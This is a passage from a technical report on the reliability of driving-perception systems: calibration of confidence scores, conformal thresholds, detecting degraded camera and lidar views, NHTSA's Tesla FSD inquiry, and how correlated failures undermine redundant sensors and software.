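Another approach is to check whether an object resembles anything in the training data. The detectors in *Query2Uncertainty* represent each candidate object internally as 256 numbers. Beemelmanns and colleagues collected these numbers for every correct detection in the training set and fitted a statistical model to them. For a new object, the model gives a density, which is high if similar combinations were common in training and low if they were rare. The densities fell steadily as the researchers made test images brighter.

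They then used the density to adjust the repairs. In the version based on temperature scaling, a low density raises the temperature:

T for this object = T × (1 + 0.2 × tanh(s × d))

Here d is the object's deviation from the usual density, in standard deviations, and s is a constant fitted on labelled data. Because tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the temperature can change by at most 20 per cent. This prevents extreme corrections, but it also means that a score of 0.95 can fall no lower than 0.92, and the example above needs 0.40. Even without that cap, no temperature can bring the score below 0.5, because dividing a positive logit by a positive number leaves it positive.

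The staircase version has no such limit, because it feeds a weighted sum of score and density into the staircase. With one staircase for all classes, this reduced the lidar's error under altered conditions from 15.7 to 10.0 points. With one per class, the error fell only from 7.1 to 6.9 for the lidar and from 7.4 to 7.2 for the camera. In simulated fog, the camera's error rose from 5.9 to 6.9. The density adds some information, but most of the benefit came from treating the classes separately.

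Density, like the confidence score, exists only for objects the detector has proposed, so neither can reveal an object it missed. Some researchers therefore estimate uncertainty for the whole image. The detectors in *Towards Building Self Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) do this so that they can flag a scene for a person to handle. This could work even when the detector proposes no objects, and it resembles monitoring the sensor's view for fog or dirt.

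### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's outputs into statements with a guaranteed error rate, whatever the model. For a detector, a useful version is conformal risk control, which sets the score threshold so that the detector misses no more than a chosen share of objects. It takes three steps:

1. Run the detector on n labelled images and calculate, for each possible threshold, the average share of objects missed per image. Call this share R.
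2. Keep the thresholds for which R × n ÷ (n + 1) + 1 ÷ (n + 1) is no larger than the permitted share.
3. Use the highest of them, because it produces the fewest false detections.

The extra term allows for the next image being worse than those in the sample. With 100 images and a permitted miss rate of 20 per cent, the measured rate must be at most 19.2 per cent. The average miss rate on new images is then at most 20 per cent, even if the scores are badly calibrated.

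The proof assumes that the labelled images and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability would be the same in any order. Weather violates this assumption because it persists from one image to the next. A car that enters a fog bank will see fog in its next thousand images, even if few of the labelled images were foggy. The theory shows how much the guarantee weakens, but only in terms of the difference between the old and new conditions, which nobody knows while driving.

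Taylor and colleagues tested this on 889 photographs of fog, rain, sand and snow. In each of 200 trials, they set the threshold on a random half of the photographs and checked it on the other half. A single threshold for all four conditions exceeded the 20 per cent limit on the miss rate in fog in 98 per cent of trials. With a separate threshold for each condition, the average miss rate was between 18.8 and 19.4 per cent in all four, with 1.6 to 6.2 false detections per image.

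Using separate thresholds requires detecting which condition the car is in, and the team tried and failed to recognise fog from the camera alone. No threshold can guarantee a miss rate below the share of objects that the detector misses at every threshold.

Other conformal methods add a margin around each box so that the enlarged box contains the real object with a chosen probability. Taylor and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment in which boxes with margins designed to contain the object 90 per cent of the time did so 88 per cent of the time. Boxes with margins based on an ensemble did so 21 per cent of the time. These methods cover only the objects the detector has found, so the percentages leave out any it missed.

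### Calibration and ranking

A well-calibrated score can still be useless for finding errors. Suppose detector A gives every detection a score of 0.8 and is right 80 per cent of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate its correct detections from its errors. Detector B gives 0.99 to its correct detections and 0.97 to its errors, and half of its detections are errors. Its calibration error is 48 points, but a threshold of 0.98 removes every error and keeps every correct detection.

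Detectors A and B differ in ranking, meaning how reliably correct detections score higher than errors. Ranking is usually measured as the probability that a randomly chosen correct detection has a higher score than a randomly chosen error. This probability is 1 for detector B and 0.5, no better than chance, for detector A. A single temperature or staircase does not improve ranking, because it never puts a lower score above a higher one. Kuzucu and colleagues choose rising functions because keeping the scores in order preserves the detector's accuracy.

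The controller needs calibrated scores because it decides about one object at a time, weighing the chance that the object is real against the consequences of braking. Knowing that one detection ranks above another doesn't help it do this. A fixed threshold can replace calibration only while conditions stay the same. If fog lowered all of detector B's scores by 0.02, its correct detections would score 0.97 and the threshold of 0.98 would discard them all.

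Ranking matters more than calibration when choosing a detector because it determines how useful any threshold can be. Engineers can turn well-ranked scores into probabilities if they have labelled data from the right conditions, but recalibration cannot separate detector A's errors from its correct detections. It cannot help in the fog example either, where one group of detections scoring 0.95 is right 96 per cent of the time and another group with the same score is right 40 per cent of the time. Separating the two groups requires information from outside the score, such as a measurement of visibility.

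### Uses for an untrusted score

Software that treats the confidence score as another reading that may be wrong can still use it to rank detections, for example to choose between overlapping boxes or to decide which objects a slow check should examine first.

A confidence score can also contribute to the estimate that an object exists, provided the system limits its influence. Suppose a camera detection has a score of 0.95, and a lidar check confirms 90 per cent of real objects and 5 per cent of false ones, independently of the camera. If the lidar finds nothing and the system takes the score at face value, the probability that the object is real is 67 per cent, so the camera detection outweighs the lidar result. If the system instead replaces 0.95 with 0.40, the lowest share of correct detections measured in any condition the car might be in, the probability is 6.6 per cent. That is too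 low for hard braking if the driver is alert, but above the 1 per cent threshold that applies if nobody else will react. If the lidar does confirm the object, the probability is 92 per cent even with the lower starting value.

A low score should prompt a search for more evidence. Deleting low-scoring objects, as the filters described earlier do, is a mistake because shift can lower the scores of real objects.

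A car can also check its confidence scores for errors by adding them up. Taylor and colleagues note that the sum of (1 − probability) over all accepted detections gives the expected number of false ones, without labels. If a car accepts 200 different objects at an average probability of 0.95, about 10 should be false. If the lidar finds nothing at 80 of those places, either the scores do not fit the current conditions or the lidar is failing, and the car has a reason to distrust both until it knows which.

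## Detecting that a sensor's view is degraded

A car should also check whether a sensor's view is good enough before relying on its object list, because confidence scores can be wrong in fog and cannot reveal missed objects. This check, called degradation detection, produces a description of the view, such as "lens blocked" or "visibility 100 metres", so it can reveal a problem even when the object list is empty.

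### Contrast, saturation and blocked lenses

Fog, dust and glare reduce contrast, the difference in brightness between an object and its background. A program can measure contrast by looking for sharp edges. It can also count saturated pixels, which are already at their highest value and don't change if the light gets brighter. If low sun shines into the lens, a white lorry and the sky behind it can both reach that value, and the lorry's outline disappears.

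Averages over the whole image are nearly useless for detecting a degraded view. In an image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 50 metres ahead covers about 36 by 30 pixels. A 200 by 200 pixel patch of glare can hide the car completely while filling only 2 per cent of the image. A monitor therefore has to divide the image into tiles and judge the ones that show the road ahead. Even then, low contrast in a tile can have harmless causes, such as a snowfield, a tunnel wall or an empty sky.

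Dirt on a lens has a more distinctive sign, because it stays at the same pixels while the scene moves. A monitor can flag any image tile whose pattern has barely changed over the last 200 metres of driving. The test doesn't work while the vehicle is stopped. It is weakest in the middle of the image, where distant vehicles appear, because the scene there hardly moves on a straight road.

Condensation is harder to recognise because it blurs the image without leaving an outline. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that moisture can collect between the lens and outer cover of Tesla's cameras, and that the cars sometimes fail to detect it. Comparing images across cameras helps distinguish condensation from fog on the road, because fog affects every camera and condensation often affects only one.

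### Estimating the visibility range

The fog formula in the section on sensor disagreement also works in reverse. The difference in brightness between white paint and asphalt shrinks by the factor e^(−βd) over a distance d, so two lane markings at known distances reveal β, the density of the fog:

- β = ln(difference at d₁ ÷ difference at d₂) ÷ (d₂ − d₁)
- visibility = 3.0 ÷ β

Visibility is commonly defined as the distance at which 5 per cent of the contrast is left. If the contrast is 60 units at 20 metres and 24 units at 50 metres, the extinction coefficient β is 0.031 per metre and the visibility is 98 metres.

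The method assumes both markings had the same contrast to begin with. If the nearer one is worn and shows a difference of only 30 units, the estimate rises to about 400 metres. Wear on the further one would make the estimate too low, which is the safer error. Using many markings reduces both errors.

A detector's range differs from the distance a person can see. A detector that needs 20 per cent of the original contrast would find objects only up to 53 metres away in this fog. Engineers have to measure how much contrast each detector needs, and measure it again after retraining.

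### Lidar returns, maps and other sensors

A lidar fires a known number of pulses per turn, so its data have an expected size, unlike an object list. Suppose it can detect a dark car up to 200 metres away in clear air. The echoes from the car weaken with the square of the distance, and fog weakens them further by a factor of e^(−2αR), where R is the distance and α is the fog's extinction coefficient. With α at 0.03 per metre, the detection range falls to about 48 metres.

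In fog, a lidar's total number of points may change much less than its view does, because the fog itself reflects some pulses. A better measure is the number of points from places that should return them. For example, if the lidar is 2 metres above a flat road, a beam pointing 2 degrees downwards meets the surface after 57 metres. If most such beams stop returning points from the road, the view is poor or the road is wet, since a wet surface reflects much of the light away from the car. Dirt on the lidar's window blocks the same group of neighbouring beams on every turn.

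A map allows a more direct test, which measures the detector itself rather than a property of the image. The map lists signs, poles and other permanent objects, so the car can record how far away its detector first finds each one. If the detector normally finds signs at 120 metres and now finds them only at 50, its range has shrunk, whatever the reason. The test is slow, because with one sign every 100 metres, a car at 30 metres per second needs almost 7 seconds to get from the first sign to the third. A parked lorry or an outdated map can also explain a missing sign.

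A car with a second type of sensor can use other traffic to detect that its camera's view is degraded. Radar passes through fog with little loss, so the car can measure what share of the moving vehicles tracked by radar the camera also detects at each distance. A falling share suggests that the camera's view is degraded. A car with only cameras can't make this comparison because the same fog affects them all.

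### Trained monitors and their tests

Many recent monitors are neural networks that assess the image as a whole. Training them requires images labelled with the type and severity of the degradation, which real driving recordings rarely have. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (2026) therefore uses only artificially degraded images, made by applying 12 kinds of degradation at controlled severities to images from KITTI, a public driving dataset. Its network gives each image a health index and marks the regions it predicts are unreliable.

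They test whether the network's index triggers a warning before a standard detector, YOLOv8, fails on the same images, and how much earlier. This matters more for safety than the share of foggy images a monitor labels correctly, because a late warning can count as a correct label. The index falls as the degradation becomes more severe, but on the road this helps only if conditions worsen gradually. Fog may thicken over several seconds, but a car that comes over a hill into low sun can lose most of its view at once.

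*VALISENS* (2025) presents a monitor for bad weather, blocked lenses and permanent defects of the image sensor. Its developers first put cameras through accelerated ageing with repeated heating and cooling. They found no significant gradual loss of sharpness or alignment, so they concentrated on faults that affect the image immediately. After checking the monitor on recorded data, they drove on a public test route to measure how much each lens condition harmed a detector:

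| Lens | Average precision | F1 score |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| Broken | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| Partly covered by a leaf | 0.28 | 0.34 |

Both scores run from 0 to 1, and F1 combines the share of real objects found with the share of reported objects that are real. The broken lens lowered the detector's average precision by about a sixth, and the leaf lowered it by more than half. A monitor that catches only complete blockage would miss both faults. These figures measure how much an undetected fault degrades the detector, not how often a monitor fails to detect one.

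### NHTSA's inquiry into Tesla

The largest public inquiry into degradation detection concerns Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, a camera-only driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes while the driver supervises. NHTSA opened the inquiry on 17 October 2024. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian.

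On 18 March 2026 the agency upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, the last stage before it either closes a case or seeks a recall. By then it had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, and the analysis covered an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. According to NHTSA's 2026 document of the same title, Tesla developed its degradation detection system when it began to drop radar in mid-2021. In the crashes the agency reviewed, this system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses also revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

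Tesla began work on an update on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

The nine crashes cannot show how often the monitor fails, because a successful warning rarely leads to a crash report and the sample is therefore mostly failures. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying all such crashes uniformly, so the count may also be too low. NHTSA is examining six more incidents. The crashes do show that the monitor and the detector failed on the same occasions, under ordinary conditions.

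### The July 2026 request

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent to Tesla on 2 July, has 24 parts. One asks how long each step takes when visibility drops:

- from the moment the obscured area comes into view until the system recognises it
- from recognition until the system decides to stay engaged or hand over
- from first detection until any alert
- from the alert until the system disengages

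The first interval matters most, because it determines whether the car still has room to slow down. Suppose a car at 30 metres per second approaches the fog in the earlier example, where its detector reaches 53 metres. With half a second to react and braking at 7 metres per second squared, it can stop within that range only if it is travelling at 24 metres per second or less. Slowing from 30 to 24 at a gentle 3 metres per second squared takes 54 metres. If recognition takes one second and the driver needs two more to respond, the car covers another 90 metres before it starts to slow. The system must therefore start recognising the fog bank about 144 metres away. A monitor that only measures whether the current image is clear will react after the car has entered the fog.

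NHTSA also wants to know which conditions the system cannot recognise at all, and how far it can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. It asks for the training data, thresholds and error counts of two components, Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, including the number of training examples with fog, glare or dust. It then asks about changes Tesla made to reduce false detections and needless slowing in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused more missed detections.

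The request names an internal Tesla document, "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla submitted in reply to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024). NHTSA considers the document relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system and asks for the related messages, tests and safety assessments. The document is not public. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) speculates that it shows radar detecting what cameras miss, but bases this only on the title and NHTSA's description.

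In an April 2025 earnings call, according to NHTSA, Tesla said that a feature it calls direct photon counting eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare. The term suggests that the network receives the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed picture. That could help, because processing often reduces thousands of brightness levels to 256 and can turn different bright tones into the same white. But raw readings cannot restore detail where the sensor is saturated or dust has blocked the light. NHTSA has asked Tesla for a technical description, test results and an assessment of whether the feature would have improved detection in each crash.

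Tesla's reply was originally due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight parts, including those on photon counting and "Radar Saves Us". The parts on time intervals and Vision Failsafe were still due in August. As of early December 2026, neither a reply nor any later step in the case appears to be public. Tesla can ask the agency to keep business information confidential, so parts of its answers may never be published.

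### When the monitor depends on the same images

NHTSA's questions about training data and classification thresholds suggest that Vision Failsafe is itself a trained classifier. If so, it uses the cameras' own images to check whether their view is degraded, and a condition that makes the detector fail may make the classifier fail at the same time.

This is not inevitable, since recognising fog is easier than finding a car in it. When fog turns the whole image white, no car is visible but the fog is obvious. Moderate fog is harder to recognise. In the example fog, an object 10 metres away keeps 74 per cent of its contrast and one 60 metres away keeps 16 per cent. Most of the road in the image looks normal, and a lane looks empty when fog hides the car in it. Taylor and colleagues found that recognising fog from the camera alone can also be too hard.

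Suppose a monitor overlooks 5 per cent of degraded images, and the detector misses the vehicle ahead in 4 per cent of all degraded images. If the two errors are independent, the car gets no warning of a miss in 0.2 per cent of degraded images. If the same thin haze causes both errors, that figure can reach 4 per cent, 20 times as high, even though the monitor still flags 95 per cent of degraded images.

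A monitor can reduce this dependence by using evidence from outside the image. A car can calculate where the sun is relative to it from the time and its own position and heading, so it can expect glare before it turns onto a westbound road at sunset. It can't predict dust this way, so a camera-only car must detect dust from the image.

The monitor can also assume a shorter range unless it has evidence of a good view. If it has recently resolved a lane marking or a known sign at 80 metres, that is some reason to trust the detector at that distance. A thin haze that no classifier recognises would still shorten the assumed range, because distant markings would fade too. The drawback is that the car would also assume a short range on clear roads with worn markings and no signs.

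## Whether redundant learned channels fail together

Engineers who cannot rely on one channel usually add another. The gains given earlier for voting rules assume that the channels err independently. A cause that produces errors in two channels at once reduces the gain, and it can turn the vote against the only correct channel.

### Lufthansa flight 1829, 2014

On 5 November 2014 an Airbus A321 took off from Bilbao for Munich in the rain. Like the A330 of Qantas flight 72, it had three angle-of-attack vanes. According to the interim report by BFU (2015), Germany's air accident investigator, vanes 1 and 2 froze about eight minutes after take-off, at 19,500 feet and an air temperature of −35 °C. They kept reading about 4.5 degrees for the next hour and a half, while vane 3 kept working.

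The frozen readings did no harm at first. The A321 has a protection function that lowers the nose when the angle of attack passes a limit, and this limit falls as the aircraft flies closer to the speed of sound. Seven minutes after the vanes froze, the limit had dropped to 4.2 degrees. When the co-pilot switched off the autopilot, the function activated at once and pushed the nose down. The co-pilot pulled the sidestick up to three quarters of the way back, but the aircraft was soon descending at 4,000 feet per minute.

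The flight control computers compare each vane's value with the average of all three and reject any that differs too much. A minute after the descent began, they rejected the value from vane 3, the only correct one. They had not been using it for control, because they rely on values 1 and 2 whenever both are available. The captain levelled off by pulling the stick fully back, and the crew had to hold it back for almost an hour. Technicians on the ground looked at the three values and suggested that vanes 1 and 2 had frozen. The crew switched off the second air data unit, which disabled the protection function, and the aircraft flew normally to Munich.

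An examination at the manufacturer found no dirt, damage or defect to explain why the vanes had stuck. The cause is clearer for an A320 that crashed near Perpignan in 2008. Flight Safety Foundation reports that a rinse three days before the crash let water into two of the aircraft's angle-of-attack sensors, and the water froze at about 32,000 feet.

Two vanes on one aircraft pass through the same rain and cold air, and the same people wash and service them, yet Airbus had judged a double error of this kind on the A330 to be extremely unlikely. Voting among the vanes could not have revealed the fault on the Lufthansa flight, but checking each vane's readings over time could have, because the angle of attack varies constantly in a climb and neither vane's reading changed for seven minutes.

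### How correlation changes the odds

For two channels that fail with probabilities p₁ and p₂:

- P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + covariance
- covariance = ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the failures. It is 0 if the channels fail independently and 1 if they always fail on the same cases. Suppose each channel fails in one case in 1,000:

| Correlation | Both fail, per million cases | Improvement over one channel |
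|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 times |
| 0.01 | 11 | 91 times |
| 0.1 | 101 | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 500 | 2 times |
| 1 | 1,000 | None |

If two channels each fail 0.1 per cent of the time, a correlation of 0.1 between their failures makes joint failures about 100 times as common as they would be under independence. When the two failure rates are equal and low, the correlation is roughly the probability that the second channel fails given that the first has failed. The second channel is therefore right only about 90 per cent of the time when the first has failed.

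Correlation also limits the benefit of improving each channel. If both failure rates fall tenfold, to one in 10,000, independent channels fail together 100 times less often, but channels with a correlation of 0.1 fail together only 10 times less often. Correlation also makes two-of-three voting less reliable. At the original failure rate of one in 1,000 per channel, the vote fails 3 times in a million if the channels are independent, and between 100 and 300 times in a million if each pair has a correlation of 0.1.

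### Separately written programs

Redundancy works well against wear because one worn part has little effect on the next. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out that this does not automatically hold for software, whose failures come from design faults. Engineers have nevertheless tried redundancy in software through N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification and the computer takes a majority vote of the outputs. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) dates the technique to 1978.

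Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at universities in Virginia and California wrote 27 programs that decide from radar echoes whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared their answers with those of a 28th, heavily tested program. Six programs never failed, and only four failed on more than one in 1,000 tests.

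If the failures had been independent, about 126 of the million tests would have defeated more than one program. The actual number was 1,255, and in two tests eight programs failed at once. Averages over all 351 possible pairs, calculated from the published counts, show both what redundancy gained and what it did not:

| | Failures per million tests |
|---|---|
| One program alone | 702 |
| Two programs together | 13 |
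| Two programs together, if independent | 0.36 |

On average, a pair failed together 54 times less often than one program failed alone, but 36 times more often than independence predicts. Pairs varied widely, and many never failed on the same test. However, one Californian program failed on all 323 tests that one Virginia program failed.

The programmers had not copied from one another, yet four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives different results when the computer rounds numbers. More than one checked whether three points lay on a straight line by testing for an angle of 0 degrees but not 180. In a questionnaire, the programmers largely agreed on which parts of the task were hardest. Knight and Leveson limit their conclusion to this one small problem and do not reject N-version programming, but they advise against trusting reliability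 figures that assume versions fail independently.

Eckhardt and Lee had explained how such a result can arise a year earlier, in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software Subject to Coincident Errors* (1985). They give each input x a difficulty θ(x), which is the probability that a newly written version will fail on it. Then:

- P(one version fails) = average of θ(x)
- P(two versions both fail) = average of θ(x)² = (average of θ(x))² + variance of θ(x)

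The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise two versions fail together more often than independence predicts, even if separate teams develop them without contact. Suppose 1 per cent of inputs are hard, and each version has a 10 per cent chance of failing on each of those and never fails on the rest. Each version then fails on one input in 1,000, and two versions fail together on 100 in a million (0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1). This is almost the same as the result for a correlation of 0.1 in the table above.

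Littlewood and Miller extended the theory in *Conceptual Modeling of Coincident Failures in Multiversion Software* (1989) to versions that teams develop by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, and the variance becomes a covariance between the two functions:

P(both fail) = p₁p₂ + covariance of θ₁(x) and θ₂(x)

If the inputs that are hard for method A are easy for method B, the covariance is negative and the versions fail together less often than independent ones would. In the example, if both methods have the same 1 per cent of hard inputs, both versions fail on 100 cases in a million. If they share half of their hard inputs, the figure is 50, and if they share none it is zero. Diversity should therefore aim to make different inputs hard for each channel, which separate teams alone do not guarantee. A camera and a radar have different hard inputs, because fog is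 hard only for the camera and a metal drain cover is hard only for the radar.

### Shared errors in neural networks

A second neural network costs much less than a second programming team, because developers can train the same design again from a different random start. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help ...?*, measured how independent such networks are. They trained pairs of small image classifiers on handwritten letters and on small photographs of animals and machines. The two networks learned either from the same images or from separate halves of the collection. They had either the same number of layers or different numbers, and either the same method of setting the starting weights or different ones. The correlations between their errors, averaged over ten runs, were:

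| What differed between the networks | Letters | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Only the random numbers | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Architecture | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Training images | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| Training images, architecture and starting method | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Changing the architecture hardly affected the correlation between the networks' errors, and using separate training images lowered it only to about 0.6. With everything different, each letter network was wrong on 10.4 per cent of images. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 1.1 per cent of images, but a correlation of 0.58 raises that to 6.5 per cent.

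Networks were more likely to share errors when they were confident. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images by how uncertain the two networks were. For networks that differed in everything, the error correlation was about 0.25 on the most uncertain eighth of images and about 1 on the most certain eighth, so if one of two confident networks was wrong, the other almost always was too. Some of these shared errors may come from mislabeled images, which count against every network.

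The researchers also trained networks with a penalty for repeating each other's mistakes. A mild penalty lowered the correlation on letters to about 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy from 93.5 per cent by almost one percentage point. A strong penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but the networks' average accuracy fell from 91 to 72 per cent. Giving the networks different inputs worked better. In a toy version of five sensors, five networks each received a view of the same three-dimensional digit from a different angle, and the average correlation was about 0.25 without any penalty.

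Detectors running on real sensor data also miss many of the same objects. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately over the same nuScenes recordings and noted which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The last two columns are calculated from their counts.

| Distance | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both miss, if independent | Correlation |
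|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% | 0.40 |

The miss rates are high partly because the dataset includes distant and mostly hidden objects, and because a detected box had to overlap the true one by at least 30 per cent. Distance corresponds to difficulty in Eckhardt and Lee's theory, since a distant car covers few pixels and returns few laser points. But distance explains only part of the correlation, some of which remains within each distance band. The correlation is weaker for pedestrians (0.31) than for cars (0.49). The camera alone found 13.7 per cent of the pedestrians but only 5.3 per cent of the cars, probably because small objects return few laser points.

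A car that accepted an object reported by either detector would find 68.8 per cent of these objects, compared with 60.2 per cent for lidar alone. If the detectors missed objects independently, it would find 78.7 per cent. Cao and colleagues left weather and lighting out of their analysis, so the figures are not broken down by condition, and the pattern may differ in fog or darkness.

Rerunning the same model is the least useful form of redundancy. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested six vision-language models three times each on a path-following puzzle. When two runs of a model failed on the same image, they gave the same wrong answer in 42 to 74 per cent of cases, even though many wrong answers were possible.

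Disagreement between different networks is not a dependable warning either. *Less Than Meets the Eye* (2026) compared the outputs of twelve trained versions of depth networks, which estimate distance from images, on sheets and posters that can fool them. The twelve outputs varied more for a wrong estimate than for a correct one only 60 to 62% of the time, where chance is 50%. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) leaves theoretical bounds on correlations between models' errors to future work, even for simple models, so engineers still have to measure them case by case.

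### The argument that independence shortens test drives

Independence between channels matters for testing as well as for driving. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), a paper from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, presents Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of formal rules for keeping safe distances and giving way. It proves that a car following the rules will not cause a crash if it perceives its surroundings correctly. Perception errors are therefore a separate risk, for which the paper sets a target of one dangerous error per billion hours. Human drivers in the United States have a fatal accident about once per million hours.

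Directly demonstrating a rate of one failure per billion hours takes more than a billion hours of driving, which is what 3.3 million American drivers do in a year. Even a billion hours without a failure would not be conclusive, because a system that fails at that rate has a 37 per cent chance of completing them without one.

The proposed solution is to use three subsystems based on different technologies and take a majority vote on whether a situation is dangerous. Let p be the probability per hour that a subsystem misses a danger, and assume the same probability that it reports a false one. The paper calls two subsystems "one side c-approximate independent" if they fail together at most c times as often as independent ones would. Then:

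- P(two given subsystems both miss a danger) ≤ cp²
- P(the majority misses a danger) ≤ 3cp², because there are three pairs
- P(the majority misses a danger or reports a false one) ≤ 6cp²

If c is 1 and p is one per 100,000 hours, the last bound is 0.6 per billion hours. Testing each subsystem for about 100,000 hours is then enough, which cuts the required driving by a factor of 10,000. The assumption is one-sided because c sets only an upper limit, so subsystems that fail together less often than chance also satisfy it.

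Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing to physical differences between the sensors. Radar works well in bad weather but reports false dangers from metal objects, while cameras struggle in bad weather but are not fooled by metal. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but in their view it makes the camera miss objects and the lidar report false ones. Since the vote counts misses and false dangers separately, these errors do not contribute to the same kind of failure. They also argue that a lidar in heavy fog will make the car drive slowly, which makes needless braking less dangerous.

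The correlation formula shows how much this argument demands, because c = 1 + ρ(1 − p) ÷ p. With p at one in 100,000, a correlation of 0.1 makes c about 10,000, and the bound rises to 6 errors per million hours, or 6,000 times the target. The subsystems must then be far better, and proving it takes longer:

| Correlation between subsystems | Test driving needed for each |
|---|---|
| 0 | 77,000 hours |
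| 0.00001 | 110,000 hours |
| 0.001 | 6 million hours |
| 0.01 | 60 million hours |
| 0.1 | 600 million hours |

At a correlation of 0.1, then, redundancy saves less than half of the billion hours.

In the camera and lidar data from Cao and colleagues, the two detectors missed objects together 1.5 times as often as independent ones would. This is weak evidence for a small c, because c cannot be large when misses are common. If two channels each miss half of all objects, c is at most 2, even if they always fail together. In the data, c rises from 1.2 beyond 50 metres to 1.8 within 10 metres, although the correlation falls. How c behaves when misses are thousands of times rarer is unknown. The study also counts objects in single frames instead of dangerous situations per hour, so it tests the assumption only indirectly.

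The physical argument is stronger for radar than for lidar. Fog can weaken the laser's echoes enough that the lidar misses a car the camera also misses. Two-of-three voting would then reject the radar's correct detection, as the A321's computers rejected vane 3. Whether the automated car slows down in time depends on how well it detects the fog.

Testing cannot easily settle whether channels fail together, because proving a low correlation takes about as much data as testing the combined system directly. Measuring a correlation to within a margin e takes roughly 1 ÷ e² observations. For two channels, Gottschalk and colleagues show that the correlation has to be about as small as p, the square root of the target rate, so measuring it takes roughly 1 ÷ the target rate observations. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*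 had reached a similar conclusion for separately written programs. It argues that at very low failure rates no experiment can justify assuming independence, and that the informal arguments for independence are too weak to treat it as an axiom.

Gottschalk and colleagues' most favourable estimate is that a direct test needs 1.5 trillion labelled camera frames. Using two independent channels would reduce this to 52 million, but a correlation of only 0.01 between them would raise it to 37 billion. They think the correlations in their own experiments would allow at most a tenfold reduction.

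### Where diversity comes from

Channels can differ in several ways, and each removes some shared causes of error and leaves others.

| Difference between channels | Shared causes it removes | Shared causes that remain | Correlation in the studies above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights or architecture | Accidents of one training run | Training data, labels, sensor | 0.71–0.74 |
| Training data | Gaps in one collection | Labelling rules, sensor | 0.57–0.66 |
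| Labels | Annotators' mistakes and omissions | Sensor, objects rare everywhere | Not measured |
| Sensor | Physical effects on one modality | Distance, hidden objects, often the labels | 0.16–0.51 |
| Use of a non-learned method | All errors from training | Limits of the sensor, specification | Not measured |

The figures come from different tasks with different error rates, so they give only a rough ranking. They suggest that developers gain more from a different sensor or different data than from a different network.

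Labels deserve more attention than they get in these experiments. Suppose two teams collect separate recordings but label them using the same guide, which excludes animals. Both detectors will learn to treat a deer as background, whatever their architecture. The guide is then a common source of error, like the shared specification in the Qantas flight 72 upset.

Different sensors on the same car can also fail together. A faulty common clock puts wrong timestamps on every sensor's data, and wet snow can cover the camera, lidar and radar on the same side. Possenti and colleagues warn that redundancy may fail when degradation is correlated across sensors or arises before the software combines their data. Knight and Leveson recommend planning for diversity deliberately. Hardware engineers look for causes that could make every copy of a part fail, then change the design to remove them. A team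 can do the same for perception channels by listing causes such as fog, darkness, distance, unfamiliar objects, clock faults and errors in the labelling guide, and checking whether at least one channel would still work in each case.

### A channel simple enough to verify

One channel can also be much simpler than the other. For example, a program can group the lidar points standing above the road and command braking if a group lies within the car's stopping distance, without identifying the points as a lorry or a deer. Buerkle and colleagues' grid and the rule-based channel that Aslam and colleagues planned are designs of this kind. Engineers can read every line of such a program, test every branch, and prove mathematically that parts of it meet the specification. They are far from being able to prove this for a model with millions of learned weights.

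Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Diverse Two-Channel Systems in Which One Channel Is "Possibly Perfect"*, show why this helps with the problem of correlation. Their bound is:

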